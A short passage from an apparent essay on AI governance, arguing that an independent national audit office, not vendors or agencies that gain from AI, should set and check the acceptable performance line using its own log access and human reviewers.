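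The conflict of interest is sharper with AI, because a company that sells a system, or an agency that saves money by using it, gains directly from a lower line. Either could usefully audit itself, but it shouldn't also set the line. A national audit office or statistical agency could do that, choose which decisions to test, and publish the agencies' objections next to its reasons. It would need its own access to the logs and people to check a sample of them by hand, because if it left the whole assessment to AI, its own reviewers could become a formality too.
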